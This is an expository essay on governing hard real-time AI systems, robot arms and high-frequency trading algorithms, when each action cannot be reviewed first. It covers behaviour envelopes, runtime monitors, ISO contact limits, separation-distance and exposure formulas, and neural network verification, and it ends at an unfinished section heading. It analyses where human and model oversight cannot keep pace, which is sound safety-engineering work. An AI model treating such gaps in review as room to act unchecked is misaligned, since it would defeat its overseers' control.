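# Governing hard real-time AI systems: assurance in robotics and high-frequency trading when each action cannot be reviewed first

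## Why each action cannot be reviewed before it happens

In a hard real-time system, an output that arrives after its deadline counts as a failure, even if it is correct. The two main AI examples are robots that run trained models and the algorithms of high-frequency trading firms. Both can act many times in the second or so that a person needs to assess one proposed action. A common safeguard for slower AI agents is per-action review, in which a person or a second model judges each proposed action before the agent carries it out. There is mostly no time for that in a hard real-time system, so the people who build and regulate these systems have to get assurance some other way.

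"Real-time" has more to do with punctuality than with speed. A video call that drops a frame gets slightly worse, while an airbag that inflates a tenth of a second late is useless, and only the airbag is hard real-time. Engineers design such systems around the worst-case execution time, which is the longest time a piece of code can take on given hardware for any input. The average hardly matters. Suppose that one cycle of the system has a deadline $D$, and that sensing, computing and sending the command together take at most $C$. A review that must finish before the command goes out, and that takes at most $R$, fits only if

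$$R \le D - C$$

A review can fail this condition by being too slow or by having no known $R$. A language model that reasons before it answers, for example, has no fixed limit on how long it takes. An engineer can cut it off after a set time, but the system then needs a rule for cases in which no answer has come, and it will follow that rule in the difficult cases.

### A robot arm and a market maker

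A robot arm that hands parts to a worker at an assembly bench, for example, is controlled by a set of loops, each a repeated cycle of measuring, computing and commanding. The innermost one, the servo loop, adjusts the motors to keep every joint on course, commonly about 1,000 times a second, so each cycle has a deadline of about one millisecond. A learned policy, which is a trained model that turns observations into actions, runs at a higher level. The policy here is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "pass her the bracket" and outputs robot motions.

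Vision-language-action models are slow compared with a servo loop. One pass through a model with a few billion parameters typically takes between tens of milliseconds and a few hundred, depending on the hardware. Developers work around this delay by having the model output an action chunk, a short sequence of future motions that the lower loops play out while the model computes the next one. A chunk of 50 motions played at 50 per second covers one second.

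That second leaves a little time for review. But the chunk is based on images taken when the computation began, so they don't show a hand that enters the workspace afterwards. Review makes the images even older by the time the robot moves. If review takes half a second, the robot starts a motion that fitted the scene half a second ago, and a hand moving at one metre per second has travelled 50 centimetres since then.

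The second example is a market-making algorithm. A market maker offers to buy and sell the same share at the same time, say at 99.99 and 100.01, and earns the gap between the two prices, called the spread, when both offers are accepted. These standing offers are limit orders. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most trading venues. The danger for a market maker is that news changes the share's value and makes its standing offers stale. The first trader to reach the exchange can then take a stale offer before the market maker cancels it, which traders call sniping. The algorithm therefore has to cancel and replace its orders quickly whenever the market moves. It faces the same deadline whether it is a trained model, a set of hand-written rules or a mixture of the two.

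*Communication Strategies for Low-Latency Trading* (2015) strictly distinguishes "high-frequency" trading, in which a firm turns its capital over quickly, from "low-latency" trading, in which it can send and execute orders quickly. A market maker exposed to sniping needs low latency whether or not it turns its capital over quickly. Such firms therefore put their computers in the same building as the exchange's matching engine, which pairs buyers with sellers. This practice is known as co-location, and *Libra* (2019), a study of fair order matching, cites an advantage of 100 to 200 milliseconds over participants who trade from outside.

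The speed of the competition was hard to measure for a long time because ordinary market data show only the orders that succeeded. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also contain failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they could see the losers of a race as well as the winner. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Races happened about once a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100 index and made up about a fifth of trading volume. The most common length of a race was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

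That number is the margin between competitors, not the time a firm takes to compute its order. The margin is more useful here because it shows how much delay a firm can add before it loses, and ten microseconds is enough to lose a typical race. The prize in a single race is only about half of the smallest possible price step, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total at stake is around $5 billion a year in global equity markets. They also found that six firms accounted for over 80% of all wins and losses.

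The London data are eleven years old, but nothing suggests that trading has slowed since. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) puts high-frequency execution times below 10 microseconds. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examined separate transactions on the Chicago futures exchange CME that fall within a few microseconds of each other. The leading explanation is races like those in London, but the public data feed omits the failed attempts that would confirm or rule this out.

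### Checks and judgements

A fixed check fits inside these deadlines because it only compares an action with preset numbers and finishes within a known time. For example, it can test whether a commanded joint speed is below the limit, or whether an order is for fewer than 10,000 shares at a price within 5% of the last trade. Each check takes a computer only a few comparisons.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, timed a more elaborate version. The system is meant for office software agents, and its core checks each proposed action against written rules and against the delegation chain, the list of people and agents through which the acting agent got its authority. With 32 rules and 20,000 repetitions per setting, a decision took 5 to 15 microseconds on average, and 99% of decisions took less than 20. Tallam calls this component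 the "reasoning plane", although it evaluates rules deterministically and interprets nothing. The agent and the surrounding enforcement systems were simulated, so the figures are for the rule engine alone. Tallam estimates that other steps in the design are much slower. Issuing a short-lived credential would take tens of milliseconds, and a live check on the state of a device could take hundreds.

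A check takes much longer once it has to take context into account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) puts a lookup in a fixed table of rules at microseconds and contextual reasoning about a policy at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. It proposes a fast path and a slow path for an agent's requests. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) allows 200 to 800 milliseconds for a model's reasoning about one act, compared with minutes to hours for human processing.

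| What takes place | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trading race, most common length | 5–10 µs | Aquilina and colleagues, London data from 2015 |
| Fixed check against 32 rules | 5–15 µs on average | Tallam, benchmark |
| One cycle of a robot's servo loop | about 1 ms | common engineering practice |
| Contextual reasoning about a policy | tens to hundreds of ms | Surapani and colleagues |
| One pass of a vision-language-action model | tens to hundreds of ms | order of magnitude, varies with hardware |
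| A model's reasoning about one proposed act | 200–800 ms | Goujon, design assumption |
| Playing out one action chunk | about 1 s | 50 motions at 50 per second |
| A person's simplest reaction to a signal | about 200 ms | textbook figure |
| A person's handling of one case | minutes to hours | Goujon, design assumption |

The benchmark for the check in the second row gives a 99th percentile but no upper bound. A servo loop that runs 1,000 cycles a second would meet about ten decisions slower than that percentile every second. They may well finish within a millisecond, but a hard real-time design needs someone to show that they do. In trading, even the average is too long, because a check of 5 to 15 microseconds can use up the whole margin of a race, so a trading firm's checks have to be simpler than Tallam's.

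Only simple, fixed checks can run before every action. Most of the questions that people would like a reviewer to ask require interpreting context. For example, no preset number can determine whether a worker is reaching for the bracket or for something she dropped under the robot's arm, or whether forty orders, each unremarkable, are together an attempt to create a false impression of demand.

Surapani and colleagues describe a milder case in which a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo. A fixed check can confirm almost instantly that a payment of $847 to an airline is within the user's $1,500 limit. Whether $847 was the cheapest fare depends on the search results and on what the user meant, and the researchers found no standard way to express that question in a form a machine could test.

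Models keep getting faster, but even a hundredfold speed-up would only cut 200 milliseconds to 2, which is still two servo cycles, or as long as 200 to 400 typical trading races. A small neural network of fixed size does have a known execution time and can run inside a control loop, so a check can be a neural network as well as a hand-written rule. But a network that small is limited to one narrow question that its designers chose in advance, such as whether a hand is in the picture. It cannot be used to judge a situation nobody foresaw, and it adds another trained component whose errors somebody has to bound before deployment.

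People can still apply judgement to a fast system if they do so in advance. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that proposes an $8,000 order. The order satisfies every standing limit, but the system holds it because the compliance department has not yet cleared that particular order. Compliance may take an afternoon to decide, but at the moment of trading the system only has to look up whether the clearance exists, which is again a fixed check.

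### What is slow enough to review

Decisions above the control loop are slower, which leaves time to review them. A supervisor or a reviewing model can read the arm's plan for the next half hour, to unload a crate and pass the brackets to bench three, before anything moves. They can check who works at bench three and whether the brackets have sharp edges. The market maker also has decisions that need not be made in microseconds, such as which stocks to trade, the largest position it may hold and which version of the software runs tomorrow.

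Tallam's architecture governs office agents that take roughly 100 milliseconds to several seconds over each action. Its first point of control is when the agent commits to a plan, and the rule engine tests the whole sequence before the first step. In Tallam's example, an agent plans to fetch a finance report, summarise it and write a draft. The rules allow this as long as the agent does not also write to an externally shared folder in the same session. For robots, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) similarly places a governance layer between an agent's plans and their execution, where it allows or blocks each call to a robot skill.

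Tallam concedes that few current agent systems let another program intercept a plan as it is formed. The more basic problem is that a plan leaves most of the action unspecified. "Pass her the bracket" covers both a slow handover at waist height and a swing past her face, so a reviewer who approves the plan has not specifically approved either motion.

Goujon offers the most explicit proposal for dividing the work between slow and fast authorisation. The book sets out a reference model called AAM/5C for AI agents that run the information systems of large companies, and it has two regimes. Under synchronous authorisation the agent asks and waits. A policy engine decides on the act, another component issues a single-use token, and an enforcement point compares the token with the act before letting it through. Goujon gives the chain 500 milliseconds, a target it should meet in 95 cases out of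 100:

- about 80 ms to confirm the identity of the responsible human
- about 120 ms to evaluate the policies
- about 150 ms to assess the agent's recent behaviour
- about 80 ms to issue the token
- about 70 ms for the final verification, the network and the log

If the time runs out, the answer is no.

The other regime is the pre-authorised capability envelope. The policy engine approves a whole class of acts in advance, with named resources, quotas and a short expiry. The enforcement point then checks each act against the envelope locally, without contacting another system or a person. The company can revoke the envelope at any time, and auditors review the acts afterwards.

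Goujon sets tighter latency targets for some sectors: 200 milliseconds for high-frequency finance, 100 for real-time healthcare and 50 for process industry. The synchronous chain cannot meet these targets, according to Goujon, and only the envelope can. But the envelope is allowed to cover only acts of low or moderate criticality, and in high-frequency finance any act with a financial effect still requires synchronous authorisation.

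For a market maker this leaves almost nothing, since every order it sends has a financial effect. A 500-millisecond wait lasts as long as 50,000 to 100,000 typical races, and even the 200-millisecond target lasts as long as at least 20,000. Goujon excludes critical embedded real-time systems such as avionics, nuclear control and implantable medical devices, because their need for millisecond determinism and their certification requirements rule out a probabilistic layer in the control loop. Robot arms are not on that list, but the need for millisecond determinism applies to their servo loops too.

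This should not count too heavily against the model, because the book is a preprint without peer review, its figures are design targets rather than measurements, and its subject is corporate IT. The division into two regimes is sound, but the rule for choosing between them does not carry over to trading and robotics. Goujon sends routine acts to the envelope and consequential ones to review. On a trading floor or beside an assembly worker, the consequential acts are the fast ones, so the envelope has to handle the acts that one would most like to review.

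### Deadlines from physics and deadlines from competition

It matters where a deadline comes from, because that determines who could relax it.

The robot's deadline comes from physics. An arm whose tip moves at one metre per second covers 50 centimetres during a half-second review, and at a tenth of that speed it covers 5 centimetres. The factory can therefore allow more time for review by slowing the arm down and accepting fewer parts per hour. This has limits, because the joints need their millisecond corrections to hold the arm up against gravity even when it stands still, and slowing the arm does not slow the worker's hand. No rule or agreement between companies would make review feasible for the innermost control loop.

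In trading, physics limits how early a firm can act, but the deadline comes from competing firms. Light needs 3,940 microseconds to get from New Jersey to Chicago, as *Engineered Simultaneity* notes, so nobody in Chicago can react to New Jersey prices sooner than that. Firms have been pushing towards this limit for years. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* recounts how microwave links cut the round trip to 10 milliseconds, then 9, then 8.5, when light would need about 7.9. The paper attributes the race to a basic flaw in the design of financial markets.

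*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to pay for speed to keep the others from sniping its quotes, but once all of them have paid, none is better off. A market maker that added even a one-millisecond review to each order would lose money to the others until it dropped the review or left the business. If every firm had the same delay, though, the order in which their messages arrive would hardly change. Review is therefore infeasible for one firm acting alone under present market rules, but an exchange or a regulator could change those rules, as some economists propose. Even then, oversight might improve only modestly, because a delay of a few milliseconds would allow more thorough fixed checks but would be far too short for a person or most reviewing models.

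For now, both systems run without per-action review, and four measures are used instead. Before deployment, developers and assessors certify a behaviour envelope, the stated set of conditions, states and actions within which the system is permitted to operate. While the system runs, hard limits at its lowest layer check every action. In a robot, a safety filter changes or blocks a dangerous motion before it reaches the motors, and in trading, pre-trade controls stop an order with an impossible price or size before it reaches the exchange. A runtime monitor also checks for signs that the envelope's limits or assumptions are about to fail. If it detects them, it automatically suspends the system and switches to a simpler fallback, such as a controlled stop or the cancellation of all open orders. After each shift or trading day, auditors review the records.

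## What a behaviour envelope contains and how its limits are derived

A behaviour envelope covers conditions, states and actions. Engineers call the conditions of use the operational design domain. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it might restrict a car to dry motorways in daylight. For the robot arm and the market maker, an envelope could look like this:

| | Robot arm at the bench | Market maker |
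|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | one trained adult at the bench, brackets under 2 kg, working laser scanner | normal trading hours, a fixed list of shares, two price feeds that agree |
| Permitted states | person and arm at least a set distance apart | position, loss and open orders below set amounts |
| Permitted actions | speed, acceleration and grip force below set values | order size, price and rate within set ranges |

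Designers of office software also use the term "behavioral envelope". *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies it to the limits on what an application's language-model agents may do, and describes a design with checkpoints where the application pauses until a person responds. A robot arm's envelope, by contrast, must consist of numbers that a computer can compare with a measurement.

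The right limits on states and actions depend on the conditions of use. For example, the ISO 10218 standards for industrial robots apply to workplaces where public access is excluded or restricted and the operators are working adults (ISO, 2025, part 2, introduction). A walking speed of 1.6 metres per second is a reasonable assumption for them. A visitor's child who runs into the cell may be moving faster, so the arm can stay within every numerical limit and still hit her.

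### States from which harm is still avoidable

A collision can become unavoidable before a robot arm touches anything. An arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then needs 0.15 metres to brake will travel 0.25 metres before it stops. If a steel post is 0.20 metres away, no command can prevent the collision. The permitted states must therefore lie within the safe set, which contains only the states from which an available action can still keep the system out of harm.

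The safe set also has to be invariant, which means that the system can always stay inside it. Let $x$ be the current state and $u$ an action from the available set $U$. Let $w$ stand for whatever the controller cannot choose, such as the person's next movement, and let $W$ be the range of such movements that the designers assume. If $f$ gives the next state, a set $S$ is invariant when

$$\text{for every } x \in S \text{ there is a } u \in U \text{ such that } f(x,u,w) \in S \text{ for all } w \in W$$

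If $S$ contains no harmful state and the system starts inside it, the controller can avoid harm in every later cycle as long as the world stays within $W$.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) describe the safe set with a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The controller uses $h$ to restrict each motor command. Their $h$ is the smallest distance between person and robot that they predict during a worst-case stop, minus a margin of 0.25 metres. They argue against using the current distance because the gap can shrink much further while the arm brakes.

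Even so, $h$ sometimes became negative in their tests on a real arm while the arm was still moving towards the person. The gap had closed faster than the estimate of the person's motion allowed for, and the arm could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger margin for such cases. They write that their framework "mathematically guarantees safety", but the guarantee covers only people who move as the model assumes.

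A market maker can also be within its position limit while its open orders could take it over. Suppose the limit is $50 million, and the market maker holds $45 million of shares and has $8 million of buy orders waiting at the exchange. If sellers accept all of those orders before a cancellation arrives, its position will be $53 million. The safe set therefore has to count open orders as well as the current position.

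### From a feared outcome to a contact limit

Analysts derive the limits through hazard analysis. They start from a harm, work back to the event that would cause it, find a measurable variable, and set a limit on that variable with a margin. For robot cells, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 leaves the general procedure to ISO 12100, the standard for assessing the risks of machinery, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 edition adds a method for assessing contact between people and robots and a list of 22 tasks that the analyst must consider, from commissioning to disposal. The 2011 edition listed 10.

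Suppose the feared outcome is the arm striking the worker in the chest. The event is an impact, and the measurable variable is the contact force. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, allows no injury and sets the limit at the onset of pain. It gives force and pressure limits for 29 places on the body. Some of the pressure limits come from a study of 100 volunteers, but the rest are preliminary values from the literature (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022, *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*).

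Behrens and colleagues set out to replace the preliminary values. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body and left out the neck muscle because the physicians thought it too dangerous. For pinching, a device pressed slowly until the volunteer felt slight pain and released it with a hand switch. For impacts, a pendulum swung a little faster each time until the volunteer reported pain. These are some of the limits they propose for blunt contact:

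| Place on the body | Pinching | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 N | 90 N |
| Breastbone | 80 N | 110 N |
| Thigh muscle | 140 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 150 N | 250 N |

A force limit becomes a speed limit through the energy of the impact, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. The model treats the body as a spring with stiffness $k$. With effective masses $m_r$ for the robot and $m_h$ for the struck part of the body, the highest permitted speed is

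$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}$$

The impact limit for the breastbone is 110 N. If the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, the torso is 40 kg and the arm is 10 kg, then the reduced mass $\mu$ is 8 kg and the arm may move at about 0.25 m/s.

Engineers can also measure the force directly. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) ran a robot against a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each. For their screw-tightening cell, they arrived at maximum speeds of 0.05 m/s near the head, 0.1 m/s near the chest and hands, and 0.2 m/s near the thighs. They used the stricter limits for pinching, which partly explains why these speeds are so low.

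The pain limits are less certain than they look in a table. Behrens and colleagues follow ISO/TS 15066 in setting limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, for a workforce they assume is 70% male. About three in four workers would therefore already feel slight pain at the limit. For pinching at the forehead, the 95% confidence interval runs from 59 to 211 N. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found pain beginning below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, tested 37 men with two impactors and found that the sharper one typically caused pain at a lower force. They doubt that one limit per body location can cover robots of different shapes.

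On the other hand, limiting force to the level at which pain begins is cautious. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising and swelling begin at about three times that force.

### The protective separation distance

If the arm has to move faster than the contact limits allow, it must stop before it reaches the worker. ISO/TS 15066 calls this method speed and separation monitoring. It depends on the protective separation distance, which *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines as the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before a collision. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from the specification:

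$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is how far the person can move before the robot stands still. At a constant speed $v_h$ it equals $v_h(T_r + T_s)$, where $T_r$ is the system's reaction time and $T_s$ the robot's stopping time.
- $S_r$ is how far the robot travels during the reaction time, $v_r T_r$ at a constant speed $v_r$.
- $S_s$ is the robot's braking distance.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, which is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
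- $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the possible errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

For a light curtain, $C$ is calculated from the sensor's detection capability, $d$, in millimetres. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes the ISO 13855 rule as $8(d-14)$ millimetres, so a 30-millimetre curtain adds 128 millimetres.

Suppose the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The intrusion distance is 0.10 metres and the two position errors add up to 0.06. Then

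$$S = 1.6(0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0(0.1) + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 1.05 \text{ m}$$

The person's own walking accounts for 0.64 metres of this, more than everything else together.

Until recently, the formula appeared only in the technical specification. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the distance formulas into Annex L, which is normative, so anyone claiming conformity has to follow it. The pain limits are now in Annex M, which is only informative, but the main text refers to it and requires integrators (the companies that build robot cells) to measure contact forces.

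The formula also gives the price of per-action review in metres. A half-second review before every command raises the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds:

$$S = 1.6(0.6 + 0.3) + 1.0(0.6) + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 2.35 \text{ m}$$

If the zone is a circle around one point, it now takes up five times as much floor.

Slowing the arm down doesn't solve this. The speed that the formula permits at a given distance $d$ is

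$$v_{max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(d - M)} - aT_r - v_h$$

where $a$ is the arm's braking deceleration (3.3 m/s² here) and $M$ is the sum of $C$ and the two position errors. Without a review, the arm may move at 1.0 m/s when the worker is 1.05 metres away and at 0.43 m/s when she is 0.60 metres away, and it must stand still at 0.32 metres. With the review, it must already stand still at 1.12 metres. However slowly it moves, the reviewed arm needs more room than the unreviewed arm at full speed.

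A sensible designer would let stop commands skip the review. That brings the distance back to 1.05 metres, but the worker's protection then comes from a fixed distance check rather than the reviewer. Many cells use an even simpler check. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) examines cells in which the robot stops when a person enters an inner field, runs at normal speed when the outer field is clear, and scales its speed linearly with distance in between. With the fields set at 0.32 and 1.05 metres, the scaled speed would never exceed the permitted speed.

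A sensor that interprets the scene can add as much to the separation distance as a reviewer. Bricher and Müller timed four neural networks that find people in camera images, and the longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds for the fastest network to 812 for the slowest. At 1.6 m/s, those delays add 0.49 to 1.30 metres to $S_h$ alone. These distances don't include stopping time, because their robot slows down instead of stopping. The delays are the longest observed in 300-second test runs, not upper bounds.

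Learned policies also make the formula harder to apply, because it requires a known stopping time. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a walking robot whose stopping time depends on its balancing policy and on where it is in its stride. No one has certified that time, so the paper uses the longest one measured and does not call the resulting distance certified.

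### Exposure before a trading system stops

In trading, a delay costs money instead of metres. Suppose a fault makes the market maker's algorithm buy the same share over and over. If it sends $r$ orders a second, each worth $q$, and keeps going for $T$ seconds before something stops it, the exposure is at most

$$E = r \times q \times T$$

A faulty trading system that sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $10,000, would create $50 million of exposure in five seconds. Five seconds would be quick for a person to notice the fault, believe it is real and press the kill switch. An automatic stop within 10 milliseconds would limit the exposure to $100,000.

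The $50 million is an upper bound, since it assumes every order is filled. A pre-trade control that adds up the position before each order could also stop the buying much earlier. The calculation matters most for faults that such a control misses, such as when the software loses track of its own trades and so every new order looks acceptable.

The firm can now work backwards from a loss it can bear, $L^*$, to the limits it needs. Let $P_{max}$ be the largest position it could end up with and $m$ the fraction of its value that the firm might lose while selling it. The algorithm has to halt at a loss of $L_{halt}$ or a position of $P_{halt}$, whichever comes first, such that

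$$L_{halt} + mP_{max} \le L^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{halt} + rqT \le P_{max}$$

Suppose the firm can bear a loss of $1.5 million in a day and expects to lose at most 2% when closing a position. If it allows a position of $50 million, closing it can cost $1 million, so the algorithm has to halt once it has lost $500,000. If the algorithm also halts when its position reaches $40 million, that leaves room for another $10 million of orders during the reaction time. With orders of $10,000 and a reaction time of five seconds, the message limit is 200 new orders a second.

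With a 10-millisecond automatic stop, the same $10 million would allow 100,000 orders a second, and the message limit would hardly matter. The limit should not count cancellations in any case, because counting them could prevent the algorithm from withdrawing its stale offers.

The 2% is the least reliable number in this calculation, because selling $50 million of shares quickly pushes the price down, and other traders may be selling too. If the firm loses 6% while selling, the sale alone costs $3 million, twice what the firm can bear.

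### Who chooses the numbers, and what tight limits cost

The formulas turn a tolerable level of harm into a limit, but somebody has to decide what level is tolerable. For robots, standards committees chose the onset of pain as the threshold and set the walking speed used in the formulas. ISO lists manufacturers, integrators, and health and safety bodies as the main groups concerned, and says the standard can also affect others, including employers and employees (for example, trade unions). All these groups had the chance to take part in the drafting. The integrator then supplies the stopping times, sensor errors and cell layout.

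These choices can change the result considerably. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes that the person moves at no more than 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With its reaction time of 0.08 seconds and stopping time of 0.15 seconds, $S_h$ is 18 centimetres, but at the usual 1.6 m/s it would be 37 centimetres. The lower speed may be realistic at a small bench, but it then becomes a condition of use, and someone has to make sure that people there don't move faster.

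In trading, the firm's management usually chooses the tolerable loss, and it naturally thinks of the firm's own capital. The $1.5 million in the example leaves out what other investors lose by trading at prices the faulty orders produced. Some harms have no measured variable, so no formula of this kind can limit them.

Very strict limits can slow a robot's work considerably. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm for 15,000 seconds under the standard rule, which assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. The arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With their predictive method, it averaged 81% and completed 789 laps. Part of the gain came from letting the arm leave its planned path slightly, and it reached only 93% of its waypoints, compared with 100% under the standard rule. Bricher and Müller found a smaller difference when they tested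 one task with one person in their cell. One round of screws took 35 seconds at a constant safe speed, 27 with a laser scanner and just under 23 with the best of the neural networks.

A market maker with very tight limits will often halt when prices move quickly, which is when other investors most need someone to trade with. Strict limits can also reduce safety, because a crew that loses most of its output to false stops has a reason to disable the scanner.

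Most ways of loosening a limit safely replace a worst-case assumption with a measurement, so safety then depends on the measurement. Himmelsbach and colleagues, for example, propose using thermal cameras to distinguish people from automated carts, so that a robot arm doesn't have to slow down for a cart. This is safe only if the camera system never misclassifies a person as a cart, and work clothes, helmets and masks weaken the heat signal it relies on.

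## Certifying the envelope before deployment

Before a robot arm or market maker goes into service, its developers have to show that it will stay within the limits of its envelope. They can test it in chosen scenarios, prove properties of the trained network and the machine it controls, or count hours of operation without a failure. They then combine the results in a safety case, a written argument that an independent assessor can challenge.

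### Scenarios and simulation

A scenario test starts with a situation, such as a worker dropping a bracket and bending down for it while the arm carries another past her. The tester varies the details, runs the policy in a simulator and records whether the arm leaves its envelope. If it never does, the real arm should also stay inside its envelope in those situations, as long as the simulated arm, worker and camera images resemble the real ones.

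The number of runs grows quickly with the number of details varied. Eight details with ten values each, such as the worker's speed, her height and the brightness of the lamps, give 100 million combinations. At ten seconds per run, 1,000 simulators working in parallel would finish in 12 days, but adding a ninth detail would increase that to four months. Testers therefore often use an optimiser to search for runs in which the arm gets close to the worker. This finds failures much faster than trying every combination, but when it finds none, testers don't know how many it missed.

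A simulation can also cover less than its documentation describes. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) compared the records of their own robot experiments with the code. The configuration listed random shifts of up to 5 centimetres in the positions of objects, but the code never applied them. The simulator still varied the starting positions on its own, so the tests had some value but were narrower than documented.

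Trading firms can replay recorded data from real markets, but the traders in a recording cannot react to the new algorithm. If the market maker buys 50,000 shares during a replay, the price moves as if it had bought none, so the test misses any failure caused by other traders' responses.

### Proofs about a trained network

A verification tool takes the exact weights of a trained network, a range of inputs and a condition the output should meet. It either proves that the condition holds for every input in the range, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

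Suppose a very small network sets the arm's speed $v$, in metres per second, from the distance $d$ to the worker, in metres:

$$v(d) = 1.25\max(0,\ d-0.4) - 1.25\max(0,\ d-1.2)$$

Each $\max(0,\cdot)$ is a ReLU, a unit that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. The arm stands still up to 0.4 metres, speeds up with distance and levels off at 1.0 m/s. A tool could prove as follows that the speed never exceeds 1.0 m/s at distances from 1.0 to 1.6 metres:

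1. It bounds each ReLU separately. The left one lies between 0.6 and 1.2, and the right one between 0 and 0.4.
2. It combines the bounds. The speed is at most 1.25 × 1.2 − 1.25 × 0 = 1.5 m/s. This is too high for a proof, but it is no counterexample either, because the left ReLU reaches 1.2 only at 1.6 metres, where the right one is not zero.
3. It splits the range at 1.2 metres, where the right ReLU switches on. Below that point the speed is $1.25(d-0.4)$, which is at most 1.0. Above it the two terms grow equally and the speed is exactly 1.0.

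The condition holds in both parts, which completes the proof.

Splitting makes verification computationally demanding. Each ReLU that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $10^{90}$. Good tools avoid most splits by calculating tighter bounds, which take into account that all the units depend on the same input.

The standard test case for verifying neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. An early prototype stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which researchers compressed into 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and recommends whether to turn. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks, for example that a network never reports "clear of conflict"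 when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Individual proofs could take hours, and some never finished.

Tools now solve the same problems in minutes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 30 sets of problems. The previous year's competition had eight teams and 25 sets, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in the ACAS Xu set, where the time limit averaged just under two minutes. They proved the property for 139 problems and found a counterexample for the other 47.

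| Networks in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Question | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with a safety certificate | 1,000–4,000 | Is the safe set invariant over the whole state space? | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice obey a rule over a range of encounters? | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Does the label survive tiny changes to the pixels? | 160 of 200 |
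| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Does the label survive a camera movement of, for example, 0.01 mm? | 99 of 100 |

A tool can handle a network with millions of parameters if the range of inputs is small enough, so the network's size matters less than it seems. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of the questions about it involve changing only a single pixel. But a range of a hundredth of a millimetre of camera movement is far too small for a robot arm, whose camera may move by half a metre.

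Vision-language-action models have a few billion parameters, and most are transformers, which are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks. The vision transformers in the competition have about 70,000 parameters, because their developers kept them shallow and narrow so they could be verified. Even if a tool could handle a full vision-language-action model, someone would have to specify formally which inputs it should check. "A hand is near the gripper" covers an enormous variety of images, and nobody knows how to state it as a range of pixel values.

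Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it usually performs worse as a result. One classifier in the competition labels only 57% of ordinary pictures correctly, while conventional networks exceed 95% on the same task. A leading tool could prove the label stable for 35%.

A proof also depends on the verifier being correct. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. The runner-up had none, although its two developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to a limit can change with the hardware. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

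### Proofs about the control loop

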